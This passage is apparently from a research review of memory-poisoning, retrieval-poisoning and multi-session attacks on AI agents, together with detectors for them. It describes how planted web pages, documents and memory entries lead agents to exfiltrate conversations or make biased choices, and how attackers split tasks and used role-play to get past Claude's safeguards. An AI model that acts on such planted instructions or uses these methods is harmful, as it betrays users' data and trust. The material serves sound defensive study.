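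Fifty conversations may be only a few weeks of use for a busy person, and the experiment doesn't show whether 500 would bring the other systems down to zero as well. The harmless history was also made up of general conversations, such as requests for documentaries to watch, that had little to do with the email and banking tasks that followed. Memories of similar tasks might compete more strongly. Sunil and colleagues found something like this when a few correct records about the same patient nearly stopped the attack on a medical agent.

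Poor retrieval of old material can also make a system less useful. The two systems that answered questions about the earlier conversations most accurately, A-MEM (77%) and Memora (75%), also fetched the planted text most often. This fits the argument in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the write and retrieval policies that help an agent with long tasks also expose it to attack. The trade-off does not seem strict, however, since Graphiti answered 70% of the questions correctly while fetching planted text for only 5% of tasks. The accuracy scores come from one question for each of the 31 histories, so differences of a few points mean little.

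### Attacks that take several sessions

MemoryDojo plants a single instruction, so it cannot show whether small manipulations add up. To test that, researchers would have to plant the same material either all in one session or spread over ten, and compare both results with the effect of each part alone. The studies below spread attacks over time, but none of them reports this comparison.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with working tools in isolated software environments and includes 77 attacks that take several sessions. Experts wrote 31 of these, and an attacking model generated the other 46 from the benchmark's tests of direct malicious requests. The attacker is the user, who gets the agent to store a malicious memory or install a malicious skill, then triggers it with a harmless-looking request in a later session.

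A run counted as unsafe if the judge gave it half marks or less for preventing the harm. The share of unsafe runs was 24.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.3% for GPT-5.4, 50.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 74.0% for GLM-4.7-Flash. The average over twelve models was 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged every model, including itself, so its lead warrants caution.

Comparing these rates with those for direct malicious requests gives a mixed picture:

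| Model | Unsafe, direct requests | Unsafe, several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.7% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.0% | 62.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.0% | 74.0% |

The two strongest models did about equally well on both sets of attacks, while the weaker ones did much worse when the attack took several sessions. Some of that gap may come from harder test cases, because the expert-written attacks have no direct version in the first set.

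Li and colleagues attribute the failures to agents not connecting warning signs from different sessions. The averages also fit a simpler explanation, in which one successful plant followed by one trigger is enough, without any gradual build-up. When the tests began with an already contaminated memory, 42% of runs were unsafe, and when they began with a malicious skill already installed, 62% were. The attacks over several sessions use both routes, and their average of 51% lies between the two. The test cases again differ, so this comparison does not rule out build-up, but build-up is not needed to explain the results.

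*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing gradual drift, but mostly within a single task. The benchmark has 644 test cases and five types of attack. In one type, objective drifting, the user tells a shopping agent to keep costs down, and the attacker adds text favouring other aims, such as quality or a certain brand, to search results and product pages. In one example, the agent bought a shirt for $13.71 without the added text and for $49.99 with it.

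This attack succeeded in 92.2% of cases with Qwen-3, 73.7% with GPT-5.1, 15.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each addition is meant to look harmless while the cumulative effect changes the agent's choice, but some of the added text openly contradicts the user's instruction to save money. A single addition of that kind might be enough to change the choice, and the reported rates do not separate such cases from subtler ones.

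In another part of the benchmark, Jiang and colleagues compared a one-off injected command with a multi-step attack that leads the agent to a harmful action through intermediate steps. On GPT-5.1, the one-off command succeeded 2.1% of the time and the multi-step attack 21.5%. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose only from 41.0% to 43.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt. The one-off command used a fixed, conspicuous message, while the multi-step attack adapted to what the agent did, so the increase on GPT-5.1 could come from better wording as well as from the extra steps.

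Only the benchmark's memory attack crosses sessions. In the paper's illustration, the agent picks up three false preferences from an email, code and a product page. Each makes it seem a little more normal for the user to upload or publish files, and a later request then leads the agent to publish private data. This is close to accumulation, because the memories support one another. The attack's success rate ranged from 34.6% with Llama-3.1 to 67.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. But without results for one false preference at a time, we can't tell whether the attack needed all three.

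Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the step-by-step injections, but 38.8% of the memory attacks succeeded against it. This is consistent with the weak link that *Plant, Persist, Trigger* found between direct and delayed attacks.

Researchers have also built attacks that depend on several memories in combination. *MemIncept* uses a set of harmless-looking queries that jointly bias an agent, because single records that look harmless tend to have less effect. *DriftGuard* mentions another, MemCollusion, which combines innocuous fragments into something harmful. These split attacks show that the number of entries can matter, but they do not require the attacker to shift the agent gradually, since all the parts could arrive on the same day.

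A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied four types of attack on agents with memory: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift over several interactions. They followed each agent's behaviour over time instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. The Regina researcher describes 2,614 simulated attack trajectories in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation.

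Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The article is weak evidence on how well such attacks work because it does not give success rates, name the models or memory systems, or state how many writes a slow-drift attack involved. A late effect also does not prove that manipulation built up over time, because a backdoor can be a single planted rule that takes effect only when triggered.

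The study's most distinctive finding is that risk did not always rise steadily. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took full effect. This pattern would not occur if every push added a fixed amount to the carried state, as in the invented example with 0.04 per turn.

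## Experiments on retrieved documents, alone and in combination

An attacker can get text into a model's context without the system saving a memory. Before they answer, many systems search a collection of documents, such as a company's internal pages, customer reviews or Wikipedia, and place the best matches in the context. Developers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Once an attacker adds a page to the collection, the write stage is done, and the attack depends on whether the system finds the page and relies on it.

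### What a planted document has to do

Most of these systems search by meaning. Software converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. It converts the user's question the same way and returns the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack on such a system. The *retrieval condition* is that the search returns the planted text for the attacker's chosen question. The *generation condition* is that the model gives the attacker's answer when given that text. The paper defines the generation condition with the planted text as the only context, but in practice the model often receives other documents too, and the attack succeeds only if the model follows the planted text over them.

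One experiment compared several kinds of planted text on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions. It used five planted texts per question, and the search returned five texts.

| What the planted texts do | Share retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Match the question, without a false answer | 100% | 3% |
| Push the model toward the false answer, without matching the question | 0% | 2% |
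| State the false answer in ordinary prose | 48% | 69% |
| Match the question and state the false answer | 96% | 97% |

The texts written in ordinary prose are the closest of these to a false web page. The search returned only about half of them, so other documents took the remaining places, but the model still gave the false answer 69% of the time. On another set of questions, HotpotQA, the search returned 99% of such texts and the attack succeeded every time.

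As in the invoice example, the input filter receives only the user's ordinary question, such as how much the company pays for hotel rooms. The search runs after that check, so the filter never receives a planted page with a false figure. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) makes this point about defences that inspect only the user's turn, and adds that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. A filter on retrieved documents would receive the page, but a false hotel rate would be as hard for it to detect as the false claim in the invoice email.

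### The 2024 attacks

Zou and colleagues ran their attack on collections of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2, five planted texts per question produced the attacker's answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Across all eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. In this version of the test, the attacker could not read the collection or query the model or the search system.

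The size of the collections matters less than the number of documents close to the question, which may be small. A page about football, for example, does not compete with a planted page about hotel rates for a place in the search results. The attacker also planted as many texts as the search returned. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of the results, so the model rarely received a correct document alongside them.

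Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that look up records of past tasks and use them as examples. Their attack, AgentPoison, plants records that lead to a harmful action, and the search returns these records when a request contains a trigger phrase. They planted 20 records among 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and 2 among 700 for an agent that handles health records.

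The average success rate of above 80% in the paper's abstract matches only the retrieval result. In 81.2% of tests, the search returned only planted records. In those tests, the agent took the planted action 59.4% of the time. The intended effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests.

That last figure is hard to interpret. In one setup with Llama 3, the health-records agent took the planted action in only 7.7% of the tests where retrieval worked, but the paper reports the intended effect in 68.9% of tests. Without any attack, the agent got only about a third of ordinary requests right, so some of those effects may have been mistakes unrelated to the attack.

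AgentPoison also requires the request to contain a trigger, so a filter on user input would receive the trigger but not the planted records.

### Whether the early rates hold

In the original PoisonedRAG paper, two versions of the attack each succeeded 97% of the time with PaLM 2. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later ran both versions on Natural Questions, and they succeeded 62% and 64% of the time. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the benchmark used a language model to judge the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues checked whether the output contained the text of the false answer.

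Newer attacks did better in the same benchmark. The two versions of CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), succeeded 89% and 88% of the time. CorruptRAG allows the attacker only one planted text per question, so it can't succeed by filling all the search results. If the benchmark kept to that limit, these results are better evidence than the 2024 figures that a model will follow a planted document over others.

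Some systems search a graph instead of separate documents. A language model builds the graph by extracting people, companies and other things from the documents, along with the relations between them, and the search then follows these relations. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier attacks worked less well on such systems. *KEPo* (2026) suggests this is because ordinary planted texts form small, isolated clusters in the graph and therefore rank low in the search.

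Attackers can adapt to this. Liang and colleagues built an attack that targets relations shared by several questions, so one planted text can affect several answers. It succeeded up to 98% of the time. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports over 93% success for an attack on chosen questions. The paper's second attack broke up the whole graph, reducing the system's accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the collection.

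The early success rates therefore hold for attacks tailored to the target system, but not for a single attack reused across systems. The attackers reported the graph results themselves, and the 98% is a maximum, not an average. All of these tests predate the leading models of autumn 2026. Evidence on somewhat newer models comes mostly from experiments on agents' memories, which can also test records in combination.

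### Records that mislead only together

In the attacks above, a single planted text can contain the whole false claim. A split attack spreads it over several. Here is a small invented example, in which an office assistant has stored two records:

- The office has moved its printing to Apex.
- Apex takes orders at its Mill Lane branch.

Both records are true, but two firms are called Apex, and the one on Mill Lane sells kitchens. When a user asks the assistant to send a brochure to the printer, the assistant sends it to the kitchen firm. Checking the facts in either record would reveal nothing wrong, and a check for contradictions would find one only if the store already held the printer's real address.

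The model can make the mistake only if both records are in its context. The first mentions printing, so a search based on the user's request will probably return it. The second mentions neither printing nor brochures, so the search may return other records instead. If the search returns each record 60% of the time, independently, it returns both 36% of the time. With three such records, it returns all three about 22% of the time.

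Gao, Xia and colleagues measured this kind of harm in *MemPoison*, the July 2026 benchmark with the example of two software environments. (Wang, Yang and colleagues used the same name for a different paper in May 2026. Their *MemPoison* is an attack that gets a memory past software that filters and rewrites text before storing it, and a trigger phrase later activates that memory. Its success rates of up to 95% don't concern records in combination.)

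The benchmark by Gao and colleagues has 353 cases with one openly harmful record, 253 in which the attack needs several records together, and 621 with a dormant record that matters only in certain situations. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash. The search returned three records for each request, and an attack counted as successful if the answer matched the attacker's target.

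| Planted material | No defence | Check at writing | Lower rank for less trusted sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 43.7% |
| Several records together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| One dormant record | 76.7% | 27.8% | 71.8% |

Without a defence, the split attacks' success rate ranged from 43.0% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B to 59.7% for GPT-5, so the stronger model was not safer here. The check made when a new record is written to the store compares it with trusted records already there and looks for conflicts and redirections. It stopped most of the openly harmful records, but the split attacks still succeeded more than four times as often as those records did.

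By contrast, ranking records from less trusted sources lower in the search barely affected attacks that use one record, but cut the success of split attacks by about two thirds. This is probably because a split attack fails if even one of its records drops out of the three places. Success also rose sharply when Gao and colleagues let the search return more records, with the steepest increase starting at around two records.

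Gao and colleagues then traced where split attacks stopped when the system had a defence that acted as records were written to the store. In 38.6% of cases, all the records got into the store but the search did not return the full set. When it did return the full set, the records influenced the answer in 83.6% of cases. They counted the records as influencing the answer whenever removing them made the answer less like the attacker's target, which is a looser standard than a successful attack.

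To find out whether the records really worked together, they removed them one at a time and then jointly. Each time, they measured how much less the answer resembled the attacker's target, and calculated:

interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

In the printing example, removing either record prevents the mistake, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If A and B were copies of one false claim, removing only one would change nothing, and the interaction would be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If each did half the damage independently, the interaction would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

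The average interaction in the benchmark was 0.176, and removing the records jointly had an average effect of 0.478. The two averages would have been equal if every record had been essential. The positive interaction supports the claim that the records combine, but in many cases one record alone probably caused part of the effect.

The 51.7% success rate for split attacks also comes from a selected set. Reviewers found that the pieces often failed to produce the intended effect together, and they rewrote or dropped those cases before the rate was measured. The automatic scoring may also raise the rates slightly. In a sample that people also labelled, it identified all 193 corrupted answers but marked as corrupted another 63 that people had judged ambiguous.

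### Stored prompt injection across sessions

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed planted text from one session to the next in an agent with a memory, a file system and 14 tools. They call the attack cross-session stored prompt injection. They wrote 486 cases about online shopping, travel and finance, and ran each case three times on five models.

In the first session, the agent receives the attacker's request and may save something from it. The researchers then delete the conversation but keep whatever the agent stored, and start a new session with an ordinary request from a victim. The attacker takes no part in this session and does not need to know what the victim will ask.

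On average, the agents saved the planted content 77.4% of the time. The content returned to the context in 86.3% of those cases, and the agents acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it returned. Overall, 41.9% of the attacks succeeded.

Models with similar overall attack success rates failed at different stages. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the planted content only 37.0% of the time but acted on it whenever it was retrieved, for an overall rate of 34.6%. Llama-3.1-8B saved 96.3% but acted on only 39.6% of what was retrieved, for an overall rate of 28.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro saved nearly all the planted content and used most of it, and attacks on this model succeeded 53.1% to 73.6% of the time, depending on the subject.

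The attacker's goal affected success even more than the model did. Planted false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences only 6.8%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how much the planted text has to override. A model can accept a false fact as background, but a planted preference conflicts with the criteria the agent already uses to choose. The attacker's claim in the invoice example is worded as a preference, but it may work more like a false fact because the user has no existing rule about copies for it to override.

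Retrieval depended heavily on how the agent stored information. Content that the software loads automatically was retrieved every time. Content that the agent had to search for was retrieved only about half the time, and 79.4% of failures at this stage happened because the agent never ran a search. The 86.3% average therefore depends on the mix of storage types in the test, and an agent that relies only on search could have a much lower rate.

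The researchers also tested four open-source filters on the planted text itself. They flagged 0% to 14.8% of attacks in the first session, when the text arrived, and 0.4% to 36.2% in the second, when it came back from storage.

### Tests that make retrieval likely

The main weakness of these studies is that many of them guarantee, or nearly guarantee, that the system retrieves the planted text. They measure what happens after retrieval fairly well, but not how often a user's ordinary questions would retrieve the text.

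In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chose the questions and wrote texts for each one, so a 97% success rate means 97% of those targeted questions. If one in 500 questions that users ask a system is targeted, the attack changes about 0.2% of its answers. It may change fewer if users word their questions differently from the attacker. In AgentPoison, the researchers put the trigger into every attacked request, so the tests don't measure how often users would write it by chance.

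In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, each case has its own store, which contains only that case's background and the planted records. The planted records so have little competition for the three places. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark for poisoned memories, tested a store that retrieves separate records by similarity. The search returned at least one forged record in every poisoned case, and forged records filled 83.5% of all the places.

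Results can change considerably when a store holds more text. Chen and colleagues' health-records agent started with only four records, and almost every attack they tried did well, so they added 700 more to make the test harder. In the MemoryDojo tests, systems also retrieved planted text less often when the memory already held a long harmless history.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) treats retrieval as the decisive step and tests it on 11 search benchmarks with 8 embedding models. It reports that simple methods barely get a planted text retrieved. This is hard to reconcile with the 96% in PoisonedRAG, where the attacker also knew nothing about the search system, though the collections or search models may explain the difference. The paper's own method, which tunes the text automatically, achieved near-perfect retrieval for as little as $0.21 per targeted question. Retrieval may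 therefore be a serious obstacle only for attackers who are careless or can't predict what users will ask.

To measure that last part, researchers would have to plant texts in a collection that people already use, take questions from users who know nothing about the attack, and count how often the search returns the planted texts. For a split attack, only searches that return every part would count.

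## Observed use and demonstrations on real products

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes in three grades. In an attempt, someone has tried to plant material in real users' systems, but nobody knows whether it worked. In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack can work on a real product, usually against an account they set up themselves. Confirmed harm would mean that a real user's system acted on planted material and someone lost something as a result.

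### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which links to the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies had added a second request to these links, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. (The report's summary gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, while its main text gives 50 and "more than a dozen".) The industries included finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All the companies were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to put a complete sales pitch into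 the assistant's memory. The researchers think the practice spread quickly because free software for making such buttons is available.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request, or whether anyone bought anything because of it. The researchers showed that the method can work by getting an assistant to list a made-up website in its memories as a trusted source. They also write that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. In laboratory tests, the share of planted claims that a system stores has ranged from a few per cent to nearly 100%, so the number of altered memories cannot be estimated from the number of links. The popularity of the buttons does not show that they work either, because a company can add one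 at almost no cost.

The report doesn't say how many links the researchers reviewed, so the 50 prompts can't be turned into a rate. For the web as a whole, 50 is probably an undercount, because the data came from email and companies put the buttons mainly on web pages. The researchers may also have missed subtler prompts. Every prompt they found contained an explicit instruction about the future, such as "remember", and the search queries they recommend to other security teams select links by such words. If they used the same filter, they would have missed any prompt without those words.

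Microsoft could also measure how often clicking a link leads to a stored memory. Its security software can record who clicks, and its assistant, Copilot, stores the memories, so Microsoft could compare the two, at least for people who use both.

The text in these links arrives as the user's own message, whereas the false claim in the invoice email reached the agent as a tool result. A system that labels each memory with its source would probably label this one as coming from the user, and a check that separates the user's instructions from outside content would treat the request as the user's. But the input filter receives the whole request in plain words, so a per-request control has a fair chance of catching it. The biased recommendation comes in a later session, but the attack needs only one write to memory.

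### TrapDoor and the instruction files of coding agents

In May 2026, attackers began publishing malicious packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, public collections of ready-made code for programmers. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports more than 34 packages in over 384 versions, the earliest from 22 May. The campaign, called TrapDoor, targeted cryptocurrency and AI developers with packages designed to steal cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and browser data.

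Coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code start work by reading a file of standing instructions, named .cursorrules or CLAUDE.md, which is a form of carried state. SOCRadar, a security company, advises developers who may have been exposed to the TrapDoor campaign to check these files for unexpected changes. It warns that even a small change can have an effect if it stays in a project or in a template that several projects use. This advice implies that TrapDoor tampers with instruction files, which would make it an attempt by criminals, rather than marketers, to alter agents' carried state.

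An altered instruction file can have the same effect as a poisoned memory. Malware already running on a developer's computer can write to the file directly, so the model never decides whether to save the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's main protection in the memory experiments was its reluctance to store false claims about how it should act, which would not help here. The agent loads the file automatically, as Hermes does with its memory, so the attacker doesn't depend on a search to find it.

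SOCRadar notes that public reports do not establish a definitive list of victims or the size of their losses. Even a confirmed theft would not show that an agent had followed an altered file, because the packages can steal passwords without an agent's help.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated a memory attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in September 2024. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory. In every new conversation after that, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to a server he controlled by loading an invisible image from the server with the text in the image's address.

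OpenAI treated memory planting and data theft as separate problems. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June he reported the full attack, including the theft of conversations, and in September OpenAI released a fix. The fix stopped the app from sending text out through images, but websites and documents could still write to memory. An attacker could therefore still use planted memories to bias ChatGPT's advice, since that didn't require sending any text out.

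Rehberger first reported the image problem in April 2023. OpenAI partly fixed it in the web version that December, but the macOS and Android apps released in 2024 had the same weakness. The memory feature then made the problem more serious, because one visit to a malicious page could expose all later conversations.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) shows how an attacker could get around a safeguard in Google's Gemini by waiting one turn. Gemini generally does not use sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, and this seemed to apply to the tool that saves memories. Rehberger tested the attack by asking Gemini to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. The summary ended with a harmless-looking question, and when he answered "yes", Gemini treated this as permission to save what the document had specified.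 It stored a false nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. When he later asked how old he was, Gemini used the false memory.

This is a small example of the weakness in per-request controls. The untrusted document arrives in one request and the user's "yes" in the next, so a safeguard that applies only to the first request doesn't prevent a memory write during the second. The OpenClaw tests in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* later showed the same effect, with commands triggered by a word of agreement saved to memory far more often than plain ones.

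Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low, though its product team might still decide to fix it. The rating has some basis, because the user has to open a malicious document and then keep talking in the same conversation, and Gemini shows a notice with a link to the saved information when it saves a memory. Rehberger replies that the impact on an individual user can still be significant. According to Techzine, a technology news site, Google had earlier limited Gemini's display of links, which closed the known route for stealing data, but took no further steps against the delayed technique. OpenAI had likewise blocked a route for stealing data without fixing the underlying problem.

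*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrates an attack through compaction against Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. Researchers at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages. They used Amazon's default prompts and turned on memory. At the end of each session, a model writes a summary, which Bedrock adds to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

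In the demonstration, the victim asks the assistant to read a web page that contains hidden text. The text targets the summariser, so the assistant's reply looks normal and would pass an output filter. When the session ends, the summariser copies the attacker's instructions into memory. In a later session, the assistant uses its web tool to send the user's conversation history to the attacker without telling the user.

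Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock, since any agent that summarises untrusted text faces the same problem. Amazon welcomed the research but said the risk was easy to reduce by turning on Bedrock Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. The researchers had left Guardrails off, so their demonstration does not test this claim. Whether the policy would have stopped the attack depends partly on whether the filter receives the web page or only the user's message and the assistant's reply. The demonstration is good evidence about an agent with default prompts and no filter, but weaker evidence about deployed agents, some of which will have filters or tools that cannot send data to an unknown address. Neither company is disinterested, since Amazon sells Bedrock and Palo Alto Networks, which Unit 42 is part of, sells products that protect against such attacks.

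More recently, Pulipaka and colleagues tried attacks by hand on the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and nearly all of them worked. Attackers could therefore still use outside content to write to both products' memories in 2026, long after OpenAI had fixed the image problem.

### GTG-1002, a split attack with real victims

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers stole data from organisations, though they did not use memory poisoning. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

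The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude lacked the context that would have revealed the purpose. The software tracked progress and combined the results across sessions.

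This is a split attack whose parts were combined outside the model, as in the piecemeal extraction that Glukhov and colleagues studied. The attackers were Claude's users and did not plant anything in someone else's assistant. Claude carried information between sessions, including files that listed stolen passwords and recorded progress, but these were the attackers' own notes and worked as intended.

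It is uncertain how much splitting the work into small tasks contributed. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers mentions the small, innocent-looking tasks first, while its full report calls role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Some of the tasks look legitimate only to someone who already believes the story about testing defences. One example in the report is extracting scrambled passwords from a company's database and creating a hidden account there. A filter might well have blocked that task if it had arrived without the story. The story may therefore have mattered as much as the splitting, or more.

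At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, so the attack was not slow in the ordinary sense. Anthropic first published a figure of thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which suggests that monitoring activity over time can catch a split attack that individual checks miss. An attacker who sent a few requests a day from several accounts would be much harder to spot.

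All of this is Anthropic's own account, and the report contains no logs or technical traces that outsiders could use to check it. Publishing the story could hurt Anthropic, because it shows criminals getting past the company's safeguards, but could also help by showing that its model is capable and its monitoring works. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, has an entry on the campaign, but it is so close to Anthropic's account that it shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation.

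The method has since spread, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the same operating model, in which an AI system carries out most of an intrusion under light human direction, in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. That does not mean every group also disguised its work by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so the report can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

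### How common the attacks are

None of these accounts identifies a person or company that suffered a loss because an assistant acted on a planted memory. However, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the "Summarize with AI" links as an incident in which harm occurred. The entry's AI-generated text bases its claim of harm on Microsoft's observation of real attempts, and it misreports more than 50 prompts from 31 companies as more than 50 companies. A count of incidents based on such entries would include harm that the original study did not measure.

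In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most of the examples come from security researchers. The article gives no figures to support this, but his view is still some evidence because his job is to follow what attackers do. It is also compatible with Microsoft's findings, which were about businesses promoting themselves.

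In the same article, Kasabji points out that attacks might go unnoticed because a planted memory may involve no malware, stolen password or hijacked account for ordinary security tools to find. Rob O'Connor, a security executive at the technology company Insight, adds that the effects may appear weeks or months later, when people have forgotten the original interaction. The simulated attacks that the researchers in Regina and Calgary studied also suggest that attacks might go unnoticed, but iXBT's coverage, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), notes that a simulation does not show how common such attacks are in practice.

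The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if victims would usually notice and report them. For example, if one case in 100 became public, there would be about a 37% chance of hearing of none after 100 real cases, and about a 5% chance after 300. If half of all cases became public, the chance of hearing of none would be less than 2% after only six.

The share of cases that become public probably varies widely by type of harm. When an agent pays the wrong account, the payment appears in the books and the supplier complains. An invoice copied to an extra recipient is easier to miss, although the recipient's address may remain in the sent mail. When an assistant recommends a company a little too warmly, the user sees no sign of it. The lack of reports is therefore moderate evidence against widespread payment fraud through planted memories, but almost no evidence about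 biased recommendations, which the 31 companies were trying to get.

Criminals have also begun to attack at least one product with a persistent memory, which could retain planted text. Anthropic lists prompt injection against this product, OpenClaw, among the methods that opportunistic attackers use, but does not say there whether any of them tried to write to its memory.

This record contains no cases of gradual drift. O'Connor expects attackers to move towards influencing an agent's understanding little by little, spreading their attempts over many interactions to avoid detection. Attackers have little reason to do this yet, since a single malicious document or web page was enough in the demonstrations by Rehberger and Unit 42.

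## Experiments on detection across turns and sessions

A detector that carries information from one turn to the next can catch attacks that a per-request control misses. Researchers have tried storing this information as, for example, a running score, a set of numbers for each message, or a short record of which forbidden patterns have begun.

Two figures matter for any of these designs: the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A developer can usually catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms, so some studies instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score from the detector than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

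### Running risk scores

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* recalculates three signals after every turn:

- **Drift:** how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening aim.
- **Disclosure:** how much the model's replies have revealed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive details count for more, and so does a nearly complete profile.
- **Compliance:** whether the model has refused less and less often over the last six turns.

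By default, the software combines them like this:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

This combination works poorly. Its AUC was about 0.60 on 1,200 synthetic eight-turn conversations, half attacks and half harmless conversations on the same topics. On a later set with five kinds of attack, its AUC was 0.52. The best weights from a search, which put 95% on compliance and nothing on drift, raised that only to 0.78. Even the compliance signal is hard to interpret, because it relies on a list of refusal phrases and agreed with Llama Guard 3's labels on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

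The paper's main detector is therefore a small neural network that learns to combine these signals with others, such as the length of each reply. After training only on synthetic attacks, it reached an AUC of 0.92 on 972 conversations with attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard, an openly available moderation model that reads the full conversation, scored 0.997 on the same conversations, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.70. The paper also reports that its network had no false positives on ordinary chats. But when the network was trained on four kinds of attack and tested on the fifth, its average AUC was only about 0.65, so it seems to have learned the features of particular attacks more than any general sign of rising risk.

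The same paper shows that scores on CoSafe, an older set of 1,800 conversations, can be misleading. Every attack in the set has three user messages and every harmless conversation has one, so a program that only counts messages would get a perfect score.

### Attention over separately encoded messages

A detector could also read the whole conversation as one text, but the computation grows quickly with length because most language models use attention, which compares every token with every other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, that is nearly 38 million comparisons per layer.

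Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, instead process each message separately, which cuts the comparisons at this stage to about 1.6 million per layer. This produces a list of numbers summarizing each message and another list for each token. A second, smaller network compares the message summaries and can also use the lists for individual tokens.

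The researchers, who work at the security company Zscaler, trained their detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They also tested versions with parts removed, and several language models acting as judges:

| Detector | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Without looking back at words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
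| Without comparing summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation | 37.0% | 3.2% |

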